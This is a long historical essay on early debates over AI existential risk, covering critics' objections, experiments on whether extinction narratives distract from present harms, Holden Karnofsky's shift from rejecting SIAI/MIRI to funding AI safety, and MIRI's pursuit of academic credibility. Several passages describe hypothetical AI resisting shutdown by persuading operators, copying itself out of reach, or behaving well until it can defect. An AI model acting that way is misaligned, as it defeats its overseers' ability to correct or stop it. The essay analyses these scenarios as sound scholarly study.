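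The dates deserve less trust. When Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would do every task better than people, the forecasts implied an even chance within 45 years. When they asked when machines would replace people in every occupation, the figure was 122 years, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Nobody can decide when to start work from a forecast that moves by 77 years with the wording. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to such polls more generally. They say the polls collect personal judgements about something that has never happened, and that people then treat the answers like the odds of a coin toss.

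### "It misunderstands intelligence"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, thought that people who worried about malevolent AI were confusing recent progress in one part of the field with the far harder job of building a machine with feelings and a will of its own. In a 2014 essay he compared them to someone who sees car engines becoming more efficient and concludes that warp drives are just around the corner. He saw no reason to worry for the next few hundred years.

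Russell replied that he was worried about machines that were very good at making decisions and had been given the wrong objective. Such machines could be dangerous without feelings, a will or malice. Alexander made the same point about an expert who had told a journalist that smart computers wouldn't create their own goals. Bostrom's paperclip machine pursues the goal its makers gave it and never creates one of its own.

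This answers half of Brooks's objection. He also argued that nothing in 2014 was leading to a machine that could make decisions so generally, and such a machine is no easier to build just because it need not be conscious. Brooks knew far more than most of his opponents about how hard it is to get machines to cope with the physical world. On the other hand, Selman noted that deep learning's success had surprised the field, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks before the networks began to work. Experts had not foreseen the last big advance, so they could not easily rule out another for centuries.

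Wang's objection was more fundamental, because he was trying to build AGI and expected to succeed. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. On that view, an intelligent machine's goals change with its experience, so the single-minded optimiser that Muehlhauser and his colleagues feared would never exist. An AGI's friendliness would depend mainly on its education. Wang thought that asking engineers to design a safe AI was like asking parents to have only babies who would never become criminals.

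The comparison is flawed because education relies partly on traits children are born with, such as a readiness to care about other people's approval and to copy what they do. A crocodile raised in a human family would not learn to share. If a machine's response to teaching depends on how its designers built it, they have to get that design right before teaching it, so education doesn't remove the design problem. Wang could reasonably answer that this would be a different problem from the one MIRI was studying, since nobody had shown that AGI would be the fixed-goal agent that MIRI assumed in its arguments. Karnofsky had a related doubt about whether advanced AI had to be an agent at all.

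Critics still object that these arguments describe machines in human terms, saying that they "want" resources and "resist" correction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) warns that even experts slip into such language, a habit strengthened by decades of science fiction, and so assume the understanding or agency that is in dispute. But the paper accepts that a machine without human-like intentions, which it calls an "agentic tool", can pursue specified goals with some independence. Russell's argument requires only a machine of this kind. Omohundro's word "drives" was a poor choice for a claim about which actions help to achieve a goal, and it probably made the claim easier to dismiss.

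### "Engineers would fix it, or switch it off"

People usually make a technology safe by building weak versions, watching them fail, and improving them, rather than by solving its safety problems in advance. McAllester, who took the danger seriously, expected the early stages of AGI to be safe and an excellent test bed for ways of making later stages friendly. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, was blunter in 2016. If computers began to wipe out humanity, he asked, wouldn't people notice and turn them off?

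In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) draw on later writers to reconstruct a more careful version, which they call the checkpoints argument. On this argument, a machine cannot threaten humanity until people have built it, given it control of the resources it runs on, automated the economy that supplies them, and perhaps connected it to weapons, and people can stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer in the first place. Until the economy runs without human workers, the machine also needs people to produce its electricity and chips, so it has a reason to keep them alive.

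Swoboda and his colleagues distinguish checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it, which they think offer little protection. By definition, a superintelligence is better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could probably find other ways to get resources or persuade someone to provide them. An off switch wouldn't help if the machine had convinced its operators not to press it, or had copied itself to computers they don't control.

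This reply is persuasive if the machine is already far more capable than everyone who might stop it. But it is rather too easy, because one can dismiss any proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would get round it. The reply also barely covers the years before such a machine exists, when McAllester expected engineers to learn. If machines improve gradually and show their faults while still weak, ordinary engineering has many chances to work.

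The early AI safety researchers gave two reasons to doubt this objection. An intelligence explosion might leave almost no time between a harmless machine and an unstoppable one, and a machine with the wrong goals might behave well until it could safely stop doing so. Alexander thought that most of the serious disagreement was about how fast the change would be, and he saw little sign that the AI researchers who gave opinions had considered a fast one. The objection is therefore a good one if progress is slow and failures are visible. In 2014 its supporters could point to the whole history of engineering, but none of that history involved a product that might have a reason to hide its defects.

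Another difficulty with Pinker's advice is that a doomsday computer could be built without anyone deciding to build one. A company builds an assistant slightly better than its competitor's, and then another, and no single step looks like the point at which to stop.

Some critics argue that AI becomes dangerous only through the carelessness, ignorance or malice of the people who make and use it, so society should work on those failings and needn't study machine takeovers. Swoboda and his colleagues accept that this would prevent many serious harms, but argue that people cannot tell which kinds of carelessness would be fatal without thinking about how a fatal accident might happen.

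### "It is science fiction, and it hurts the field"

Many academics thought that talking about superintelligence did harm. In 2013 LeCun wrote that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades." Early AI researchers had promised a great deal, and in 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government's research council to cut its support sharply. Another slump followed the boom of the 1980s. Researchers who had lived through a slump had good reason to fear that newspaper stories about killer robots would cause another. A collapse in funding would also have hurt anyone hoping to make AI safer.

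The usual reply was that superintelligence could be dangerous even if talking about it was embarrassing and lost AI researchers their grants. Academics who feared for their budgets also had a motive to call the danger imaginary. MIRI and FHI had the opposite motive, because they raised money by describing the danger, so we can't tell from either side's motives who was right.

The objection was much stronger as advice about how to speak in public, and the more careful advocates, including Karnofsky, largely accepted it. Alexander approvingly quoted a *Slate* article arguing that Musk's talk of "demons" made it harder for scientists and policymakers to cooperate soberly.

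LeCun had feared that frightening stories would cause a slump in funding for the field, but none followed. Swoboda and colleagues cite an estimate that funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were constantly in the news. The products explain most of that boom, so it does not prove that the warnings were harmless. By 2023 other critics were making the opposite complaint, that the stories made AI look powerful and helped companies attract investment.

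### "It distracts from the harm AI already does"

In October 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about a future superintelligence were drawing attention away from systems already in use. They pointed to software that American judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the software wrongly marked black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Researchers had no agreed method for studying how such systems affected people over time. Billionaires were funding research on machines that did not exist while existing systems were doing measurable harm to people with little power to object.

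After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, this became the main objection to work on existential risk. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list what each camp holds against the other, while warning that the two camps are caricatures. Researchers in AI ethics complain that the safety camp has diverted money, recruited students more effectively, placed sympathetic people in influential positions and helped recruit for companies that cause present harms. They also question whose fears get priority, since the people most worried about extinction are often wealthy, well educated and unlikely to be harmed by a biased hiring program, and a disaster that kills everybody may be the only AI disaster that would affect them.

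Müller and Spielkamp think expected-value reasoning itself causes the distraction. In calculations like Bostrom's, even a small chance of extinction outweighs any number of unfair court decisions, however unfair they are. Such calculations also have no place for the belief that nobody may violate basic rights for the sake of a larger total. They accept that future people matter and that long-term risks are real, but they object to a method under which present harms can never take priority.

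This is a powerful criticism of anyone who relies on the astronomical numbers, but it is much weaker against the argument that AI may kill people who are already alive, because those people have rights too. A defender of AI safety research can reject Bostrom's arithmetic and still think a 5 per cent chance of extinction deserves some of society's attention.

Whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is partly a question of fact. Swoboda and colleagues divide the claim into four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering public debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it has occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. They find the claim largely unsupported. Executives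 in other industries had long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. A 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, on which they rely heavily, found that AI ethics organisations had kept their funding and that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown.

Their analysis is useful because it makes the critics spell out their causal claims. It is less useful as a test of those claims, because a handful of laws and a steady budget don't show what would have happened otherwise. An organisation's steady funding might have grown without the competition. Swoboda and his colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

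Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the claim in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people online: 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. All participants then rated various risks and benefits.

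The existential headlines did make people take existential risk more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right about public opinion, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. This is how those ratings differed from the control group's:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
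|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument implies. Only the first, +0.18, is statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it means that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI's capability to cause immediate harm. The exception to the overall pattern, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed significance after the same correction. It did not recur in the third study, where the reported figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

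So a few frightening headlines do not seem to make people forget about bias or job losses. The study did not test whether years of such headlines would, since participants read five short items and answered straight away. Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

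The critics complained largely about money and regulators' time, and the experiments cannot show what happens to either. A participant can rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten for concern, but a foundation cannot give the same million dollars to both, and an official who works all afternoon on a bill about superintelligence cannot use that time for one about hiring software. Funding and laws could therefore shift from one subject to the other while the public's worries stayed the same. Checking whether this happened would require records of grants, staff and parliamentary time, and some way of estimating where they would have gone otherwise.

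The early field had about $5 million in 2015, so it cannot have taken much from anyone. By contrast, Müller and Spielkamp put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million, and they say that one of its fellowships placed someone in the office of a senator who went on to help lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. That is real influence, but how much it took from work on present harms depends on what the money and the fellow would have done instead. The senior staff time that Open Philanthropy gave to AI risk in 2016 was certainly taken from other work, but that may have been work on pandemics or farm animals rather than the study of court software.

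## Why did Holden Karnofsky first reject the case and later fund the work?

Holden Karnofsky published his reasons for rejecting the Singularity Institute (SIAI) and, four years later, for changing his mind about AI risk. No other sceptic of the period left such a full record. People kept asking GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded in 2007, for its opinion of SIAI.

In the 2010 GiveWell blog post *Singularity Summit*, Karnofsky said it was a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's enormous risks, but he did not think SIAI was a good place to give money. In the comments, he complained that most arguments for existential risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people involved. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no figure for SIAI's chance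 of success. Nick Beckstead replied that someone who can't give an exact probability may still be sure it exceeds some low minimum, but Karnofsky could not find even a minimum he believed.

### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed his doubts by phone with Jaan Tallinn, one of the early field's main donors. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn edited the transcript together and continued the argument by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky said that building safety tools so early was like designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at 10 per cent or more. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who looks for a cure even if it is a bad time to look, and said the work felt like defusing a bomb.

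Amodei suspected that the bomb comparison was completely wrong, and that trying to defuse the bomb might set it off. Karnofsky was willing to suppose there was a bomb, but he said that none of them knew anything about bombs and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. He argued that people that ignorant might be no help to the squad and had other important problems to work on.

Karnofsky wanted evidence for choosing SIAI in particular, just as a dying patient with good reason to try an unlikely treatment still needs some reason to choose one over another. He argued that if SIAI's staff had unique insights into AI, they ought to be able to turn some of them into speech recognition or translation software they could sell. Tallinn answered that this was like requiring a cure for one disease to be useful for something else. That is a fair point about cures, but it left Karnofsky with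 no way to judge the researchers except Tallinn's word, as a lifelong programmer, that they were very intelligent.

The emails contain the first version of Karnofsky's best-known argument. He wrote that computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight without rewriting their own code. People understood the procedure and built hardware that carried it out faster. If people came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, he argued, they could build a machine that predicted the results of any action far better than a human could and only printed those predictions.

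Tallinn admitted that he had never considered this possibility, but objected that such a machine would be unstable because anybody could connect it to a trivial "master" program. That program might repeatedly ask the machine what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then send it. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to seize power, and he thought research on Friendly goals would do little about that. Tallinn conceded this but thought the research could still help by making it more likely that somebody would build a Friendly AI first.

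### Three objections to the argument

Karnofsky set out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012. He posted it on LessWrong, where SIAI's supporters would read it.

Karnofsky began by supposing that SIAI had built a superintelligent machine and believed it had an airtight argument that the machine's goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance that switching the machine on would lead to disaster at more than 90 per cent. He thought complex plans usually fail unless people can test and adjust them. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers still make mistakes in their security proofs, or prove the wrong thing, after decades of practice. Karnofsky added that the designers might formalise their values correctly and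 then find that those values led to catastrophe, or that the machine might have the right goals but a mistaken picture of the world.

SIAI itself held that a small error in any part of the design would probably be fatal. In a hypothetical design with ten independent parts, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, there is only an 11 per cent chance that all ten are. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his own figure.

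His second objection was that SIAI ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. An agent also calculates which action scores highest, but then carries it out. In nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, so Karnofsky expected that they could build an AGI that only displayed its results. Such a machine would have no reason to deceive its users, because nobody would have told it to achieve any outcome. It could also help people work out what Friendly goals are, which would make SIAI's early theory unnecessary.

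He had heard three replies to this. Some people said that an AGI would have to improve itself and would therefore become an agent, but he thought a tool could go through a set number of improvements and stop. Others said that an AGI would have to act to collect data. He answered that it could work from the data it had and recommend what else to collect. The third reply was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky thought anybody that reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, so it made more sense to work on stopping them. But somebody might prefer an agent just to get errands done, and that person might well take safety advice.

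Finally, he objected that SIAI's scenario needed a sudden jump to general intelligence. If specialised programs improved steadily instead, they might change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. Programmers might also be unable to separate intelligence from friendliness, because they judged Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Apple's assistant Siri by whether it helped people. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that SIAI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

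He had smaller doubts about how soon AGI would come, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people. He pointed out that humans are far cleverer than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them, but have not eliminated them. If these had been his only objections, he would have found SIAI's case strong. Academic critics such as Andrew Ng, by contrast, argued mainly that the danger was far away.

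Karnofsky concluded that SIAI's theory would most likely have no effect, and that if it did have one, it would increase the risk of extinction by encouraging people to build agents.

### The organisation

SIAI also failed the tests that Karnofsky applied to any untried group. Nobody with impressive credentials had clearly endorsed its views. Its supporters included the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky suspected, from what he had heard them say in public, that both disagreed with its views. Its staff spent much of their time writing blog posts and training people to be rational, and neither seemed likely to produce a theory of Friendly AI.

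Karnofsky was particularly bothered that SIAI's staff and supporters seemed to consider themselves more rational than other people. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But a person can write well about rationality without being unusually rational, just as someone can write accurately about basketball without being able to play. Karnofsky looked for successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations as evidence and did not find them. He feared that people who believed they were more rational would blame each rejection on their critics' poor reasoning instead of improving their arguments.

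There had also been a theft. Somebody had taken $118,803 from SIAI, whose budget for the year was $541,080. That is 22 per cent.

Karnofsky also refused to donate on the basis of a tiny chance of success, which he regarded as a form of Pascal's mugging. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk should put their money in a fund and wait. If an organisation receives donations just because nobody else is working on its cause, it has little reason to improve, so he thought withholding money would probably serve SIAI's mission better than giving it. He promised to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words.

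Luke Muehlhauser, who had become SIAI's executive director six months earlier, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment below the post, he wrote that before September 2011 SIAI had no strategic plan, no working donor database and no list of the research problems it was studying, and that it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. When he phoned SIAI's advisers, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice.

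Another commenter argued that SIAI could not have made its recent improvements without more money. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many of them came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies* and that SIAI had lacked "general rationality" rather than money. This was a remarkable admission, since SIAI was setting up a separate group to teach rationality. It fully conceded Karnofsky's complaint about the past, and Muehlhauser claimed only that SIAI was now reaching a basic level of competence.

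### Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI

Yudkowsky answered the second objection in June 2012. He argued that tool AI sounds simple only because people describe it in English. A machine that plans for any purpose cannot check every possible plan, so it has to search cleverly, and its answer will depend on how it searches. He pointed out that researchers needed about thirty years and new algorithms to establish that twenty moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube. A machine that could beat them at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is far more than displaying a route.

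The machine also has to explain its recommendations. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, could recommend a move, but the full explanation was a tree of billions of positions. Designers who tell a machine to give people accurate beliefs about its plans have given it a goal that involves people's minds. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader, in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

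Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for permission, pointing out that cars adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares within microseconds. He listed eminent people, including John McCarthy and I. J. Good, who had thought about advanced AI without proposing tools as the answer, and argued that SIAI was therefore hardly negligent for not discussing the idea. If tools turned out to be the best approach, he would want to hire mostly the same kind of people to build one safely.

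This reply refutes the claim that a superintelligent tool would be safe by default. It doesn't show that AGI must be an agent, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that Karnofsky's suggestion might be right. It also doesn't show that a misleading tool is as dangerous as a misguided agent, because a person who notices that a tool's plan is strange can still refuse to follow it.

Yudkowsky was less successful in answering the 90 per cent estimate. He asked how anybody could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. He wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if he had two hundred years to work on the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong, but Karnofsky's point was that the first wrong guess would be fatal. Yudkowsky showed that the figure had little support but didn't give much reason to prefer a low one. He left the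 third objection, about the sudden jump, to his colleagues.

### What they still disputed in October 2013

By the autumn of 2013, SIAI had become MIRI, and Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss its strategy. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, also attended. MIRI (2014) published a list of their disagreements that all five had approved, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) gives the edited transcript.

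Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile. It passes every test, becomes far more powerful and then covers the universe with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because a machine too crude to tell happiness from a smile would be too crude to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would fully understand the difference, but its programmers would not have realised which of the two it was pursuing. He added that a machine can correct its false beliefs when they lead to bad predictions, but nothing it observes would show it that its goal is wrong.

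That is a good answer to the complaint about crudeness, and Steinhardt moved on to a different complaint. He argued that an AI would have to learn human concepts, including what people really want, in order to predict what they do. Yudkowsky thought it would learn what people agree to, including whatever they are fooled into agreeing to. In the end, Steinhardt claimed only that what people really want would be one concept among perhaps a thousand, and that the AI might not treat it as special. If he was right, designers would still have to make the AI care about what people want, but they would not have to teach it what that is.

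The two sides were closer on tools than they had thought. Yudkowsky said that a question-answering machine without goals might be possible, but would take fifty years longer to develop than Friendly AI. He expected people to build advanced AI with the help of AI, and he did not see how a machine without goals could help to design anything. Amodei was surprised, since he had believed that Yudkowsky thought such a machine incoherent or unsafe. Steinhardt pointed out that programmers already used software to help write software. So they now disagreed mainly about which kind of machine people would build first, and later AI systems could provide evidence about that.

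They also disagreed about whether people would be able to read a machine's plans. Amodei thought this was the central issue, because people who could read a dangerous plan would reject it. Yudkowsky imagined asking for a cure for malaria and receiving a design that contained a second AI, labelled as something like an efficiency modulator. He thought AI researchers had always put making their programs work ahead of understanding them. He also believed neural networks, which are especially hard to interpret, had "lost", but Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right, and this strengthened Yudkowsky's pessimism about reading a machine's plans.

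Karnofsky still wanted to leave the hardest problems until people had better AI to experiment on. He was also more hopeful about academics, who he thought mainly lacked the habit of choosing problems by how much good a solution would do. According to MIRI's record, Yudkowsky answered that many things were going wrong at once, and that his institute might have to solve half or more of a problem before handing it to others. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough.

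### The experts' missing arguments

Karnofsky explained his change of mind in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had originally rejected SIAI mainly because nobody with relevant expertise endorsed its ideas, which he felt unqualified to judge himself, and not because of the arguments about tools. He assumed that every important subject has experts, and that the experts on this one had strong objections to SIAI's case but weren't bothering to publish them. When friends in technical jobs found the idea of a tool intuitive, he took it as his best guess at what the experts were thinking.

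In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have a specific reason to dismiss it. Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published. He thought it was a clearer version of what MIRI had been saying, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the book won a great deal of praise. Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms he saw unpersuasive, and he did not see any AI researcher use the argument about tools.

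Reports from the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico convinced Karnofsky that he had been wrong. He was persuaded because the experts had every opportunity to raise any hidden objections and raised none. He did not read the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom.

Some invented numbers show how much this kind of silence can matter. Suppose Karnofsky had been 70 per cent sure that experts had strong objections. Suppose also that, after a famous book and a conference, he had a 20 per cent chance of still having heard none if they existed, and a 95 per cent chance if they didn't. By Bayes's rule, he should then have become only 33 per cent sure that the objections existed. This weakens a reason for dismissing the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. The calculation also assumes that sceptics would have spoken up, and people who think a subject is foolish often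 don't spend time refuting it.

Karnofsky also changed his mind because he had come to expect transformative AI sooner and because progress in machine learning had weakened his confidence in tools. Reinforcement learning seemed to make it easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and deep learning made it extremely hard to see why a system did what it did. He had known in 2012 that both were possible but had thought them unlikely. He still saw some potential in tools.

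Karnofsky now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the staff at MIRI. His social circle had also changed, and by then he shared a house with Beckstead. Karnofsky thought this had played a minor part in changing his mind. A reader may suspect that it played a larger one, though anyone could check how Bostrom's book had been received.

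In the account that Open Philanthropy published, Karnofsky did not withdraw his claim that a superintelligence would probably cause disaster even if its makers had judged it Friendly. He could support the research without withdrawing it, because somebody who believes that claim has a strong reason to keep such a machine switched off and also a reason to pay for research that might make disaster less likely.

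### Less faith in feedback

When he started GiveWell, Karnofsky believed that a person's reasoning is so unreliable that good ideas come almost entirely from trying things and correcting them many times. SIAI's work offered hardly any chance to do this, so he expected it to fail.

Studying history made him less strict. His team looked through a hundred claimed successes of philanthropy and found more impressive ones than he had expected, many of them close to the donors' original plans. Research centres such as Bell Labs and Xerox PARC had produced great value with little competition or accountability. He was also struck by people who had argued from simple principles to conclusions their contemporaries found repugnant. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for example, had called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and an end to laws against homosexual acts.

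This is fairly weak evidence. People remember Bentham partly because they came to agree with him, and hardly anybody now reads the pamphleteers who reasoned just as simply and were wrong. Karnofsky anticipated this objection and answered that a few large foundations had each had several successes, and that many scientists had been right about several unrelated subjects, which would be surprising if they had only been lucky. He had also searched for great scientists who were badly wrong outside their own fields, and found fewer than he expected. But he kept no good records of the search, so nobody else can check this.

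Karnofsky still preferred projects whose teams could learn from their results, and he thought effective altruists gave this too little weight. But he no longer treated a lack of feedback as nearly disqualifying, and he would accept informal signs of progress, such as hiring people with strong CVs or attracting the attention of important figures. Such signs are better than nothing, although an institute could accumulate them for years without making AI safer.

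### The first grants

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real, but he was not sure work on it needed his money. Musk had just made his large gift, and the events that had persuaded Karnofsky might also have persuaded other donors. During the year his team studied the Future of Life Institute's call for research proposals, which Musk was funding, and decided to contribute. They then hired Daniel Dewey to survey the whole field. Karnofsky first argued in 2016 that the cause was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

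This first grant went into an open competition among researchers rather than directly to MIRI, so Karnofsky could fund work on the problem without relying on the institute he had criticised. He did think MIRI had become better run and more focused since 2012. His criticism may have helped, but Muehlhauser had begun reforming MIRI before it appeared.

Karnofsky thought he had been wrong in 2012 but not careless. He had talked at length with people who disagreed with him and had understood their arguments, and it took new evidence to change his mind. He would not call anyone unreasonable for still holding his old view. He planned to spend more time on ideas that sounded "wacky", and to require less evidence that experts had ignored an argument before he stopped assuming they could refute it. He would still investigate such an idea thoroughly before funding it.

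## How did they try to win acceptance from academic AI research?

Karnofsky had first rejected SIAI's case largely because no recognised expert endorsed it, and most academics could give the same excuse. From about 2010, the early researchers and their allies tried to remove that excuse. They made their work look more like academic research, found an AI professor who agreed with them, wrote a statement that even sceptics could sign, and finally posed problems that a graduate student could study with computer experiments. The last two steps won over the most people, but they also made the original worry less visible.

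### Writing like academics

In 2010 David Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers of mind, published a long analysis of the intelligence explosion in an academic journal. He set out Good's argument as a series of premises that a critic could attack one at a time. The premises were that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI that is better than humans, and that this will lead to AI that is far better, unless something gets in the way. MIRI (2013) classed the paper as "expository research", meaning work that organises ideas people could previously find only in conversation or on old mailing lists. The paper helped because Chalmers had built his reputation on other subjects, though an AI researcher could still object that philosophers don't build AI.

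Bostrom's institute was at Oxford, and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was at Cambridge. MIRI admitted that the two institutes' outreach benefited from "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match", and gave this as a reason to do less outreach itself. MIRI had changed its name and no longer ran its conference or its rationality training, and in early 2013 it decided to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

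MIRI chose mathematics partly because academics would find it easier to accept. A paper on AI strategy is speculative and rests on several disputed assumptions, such as the orthogonality thesis. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting any of them, or caring about AI at all. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

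One of these problems was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose a machine will replace itself only with a version it can prove is safe, and the new version will take only actions it has proved are safe. The old machine must then prove that whatever the new one proves is true. But a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent mathematical system of the usual kind cannot prove this about itself. The machine could therefore approve only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

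MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that thirty-five researchers attended five workshops in the first year. Fifteen of them had a PhD, three held a university faculty post, and nearly all were under 30. MIRI thought it had published about as much Friendly AI research in that year as in all its previous years combined, though this partly reflects how little it had published before. At the end of 2013, only one of its five staff, Yudkowsky, was a full-time researcher.

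The workshops also led to less independent work than MIRI had hoped. The leading researchers its director, Muehlhauser, most wanted to work with complained to him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that it took too much effort to understand. He had already found that academics had studied something related to every problem on Yudkowsky's list. Game theorists, for example, had been asking since the 1960s when a rational player should cooperate with players like itself. So people could present Friendly AI research as ordinary logic or economics without mentioning Friendly AI.

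MIRI could attract more people by not mentioning what the research was for, but Muehlhauser thought they would be less likely to choose the right questions. People who wanted a result for a mathematics journal could work all day on something very close to what MIRI needed and produce nothing useful to it.

The vocabulary changed as well. MIRI's 2014 research agenda was about "aligning" superintelligence, and by 2016 machine learning researchers were writing about "AI safety". Both terms sound less childish than "Friendly AI", and the second could be linked to engineers' existing tradition of safety work. "AI safety" was also much vaguer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a natural definition of the term, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. That definition would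 include work on the biased court software that Crawford and Calo complained about.

### An AI professor who agreed

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander recalled that people kept demanding more credible supporters. At first they told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. When Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were worried, they replied that none of the three was a real expert on AI.

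Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, gave early AI safety researchers their best claim to academic credibility. He began to speak about the problem in 2013, on a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The article he signed with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek came out in April 2014, before *Superintelligence*, and The Independent printed it in May. Besides the comparison with an alien message, the article argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while its long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it. Russell often repeated this distinction to later audiences. The other three signatories were physicists, so the article's claim to expertise in AI rested on him.

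Even Stuart Russell did not convince everybody. David Krueger recalls that deep learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as "good old-fashioned AI", a label for the approaches that came before machine learning. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, the leaders of deep learning, were all playing down the risk at the time. Their followers had some reason to distrust the older school, which had spent years saying that neural networks did not work. That was a reason to discount an older researcher's forecasts of neural networks' abilities, but it had little bearing on Russell's argument that a capable machine with the wrong objective is dangerous however it is built. If anything, the argument applies better to a system that learns by maximising a reward than to one with hand-written rules.

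### A letter that sceptics could sign

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together at a conference in Puerto Rico. Karnofsky's team had been investigating why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments, and it paused that work to attend when it heard about the conference. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a survey of campaigns by AI researchers, calls the conference a landmark event.

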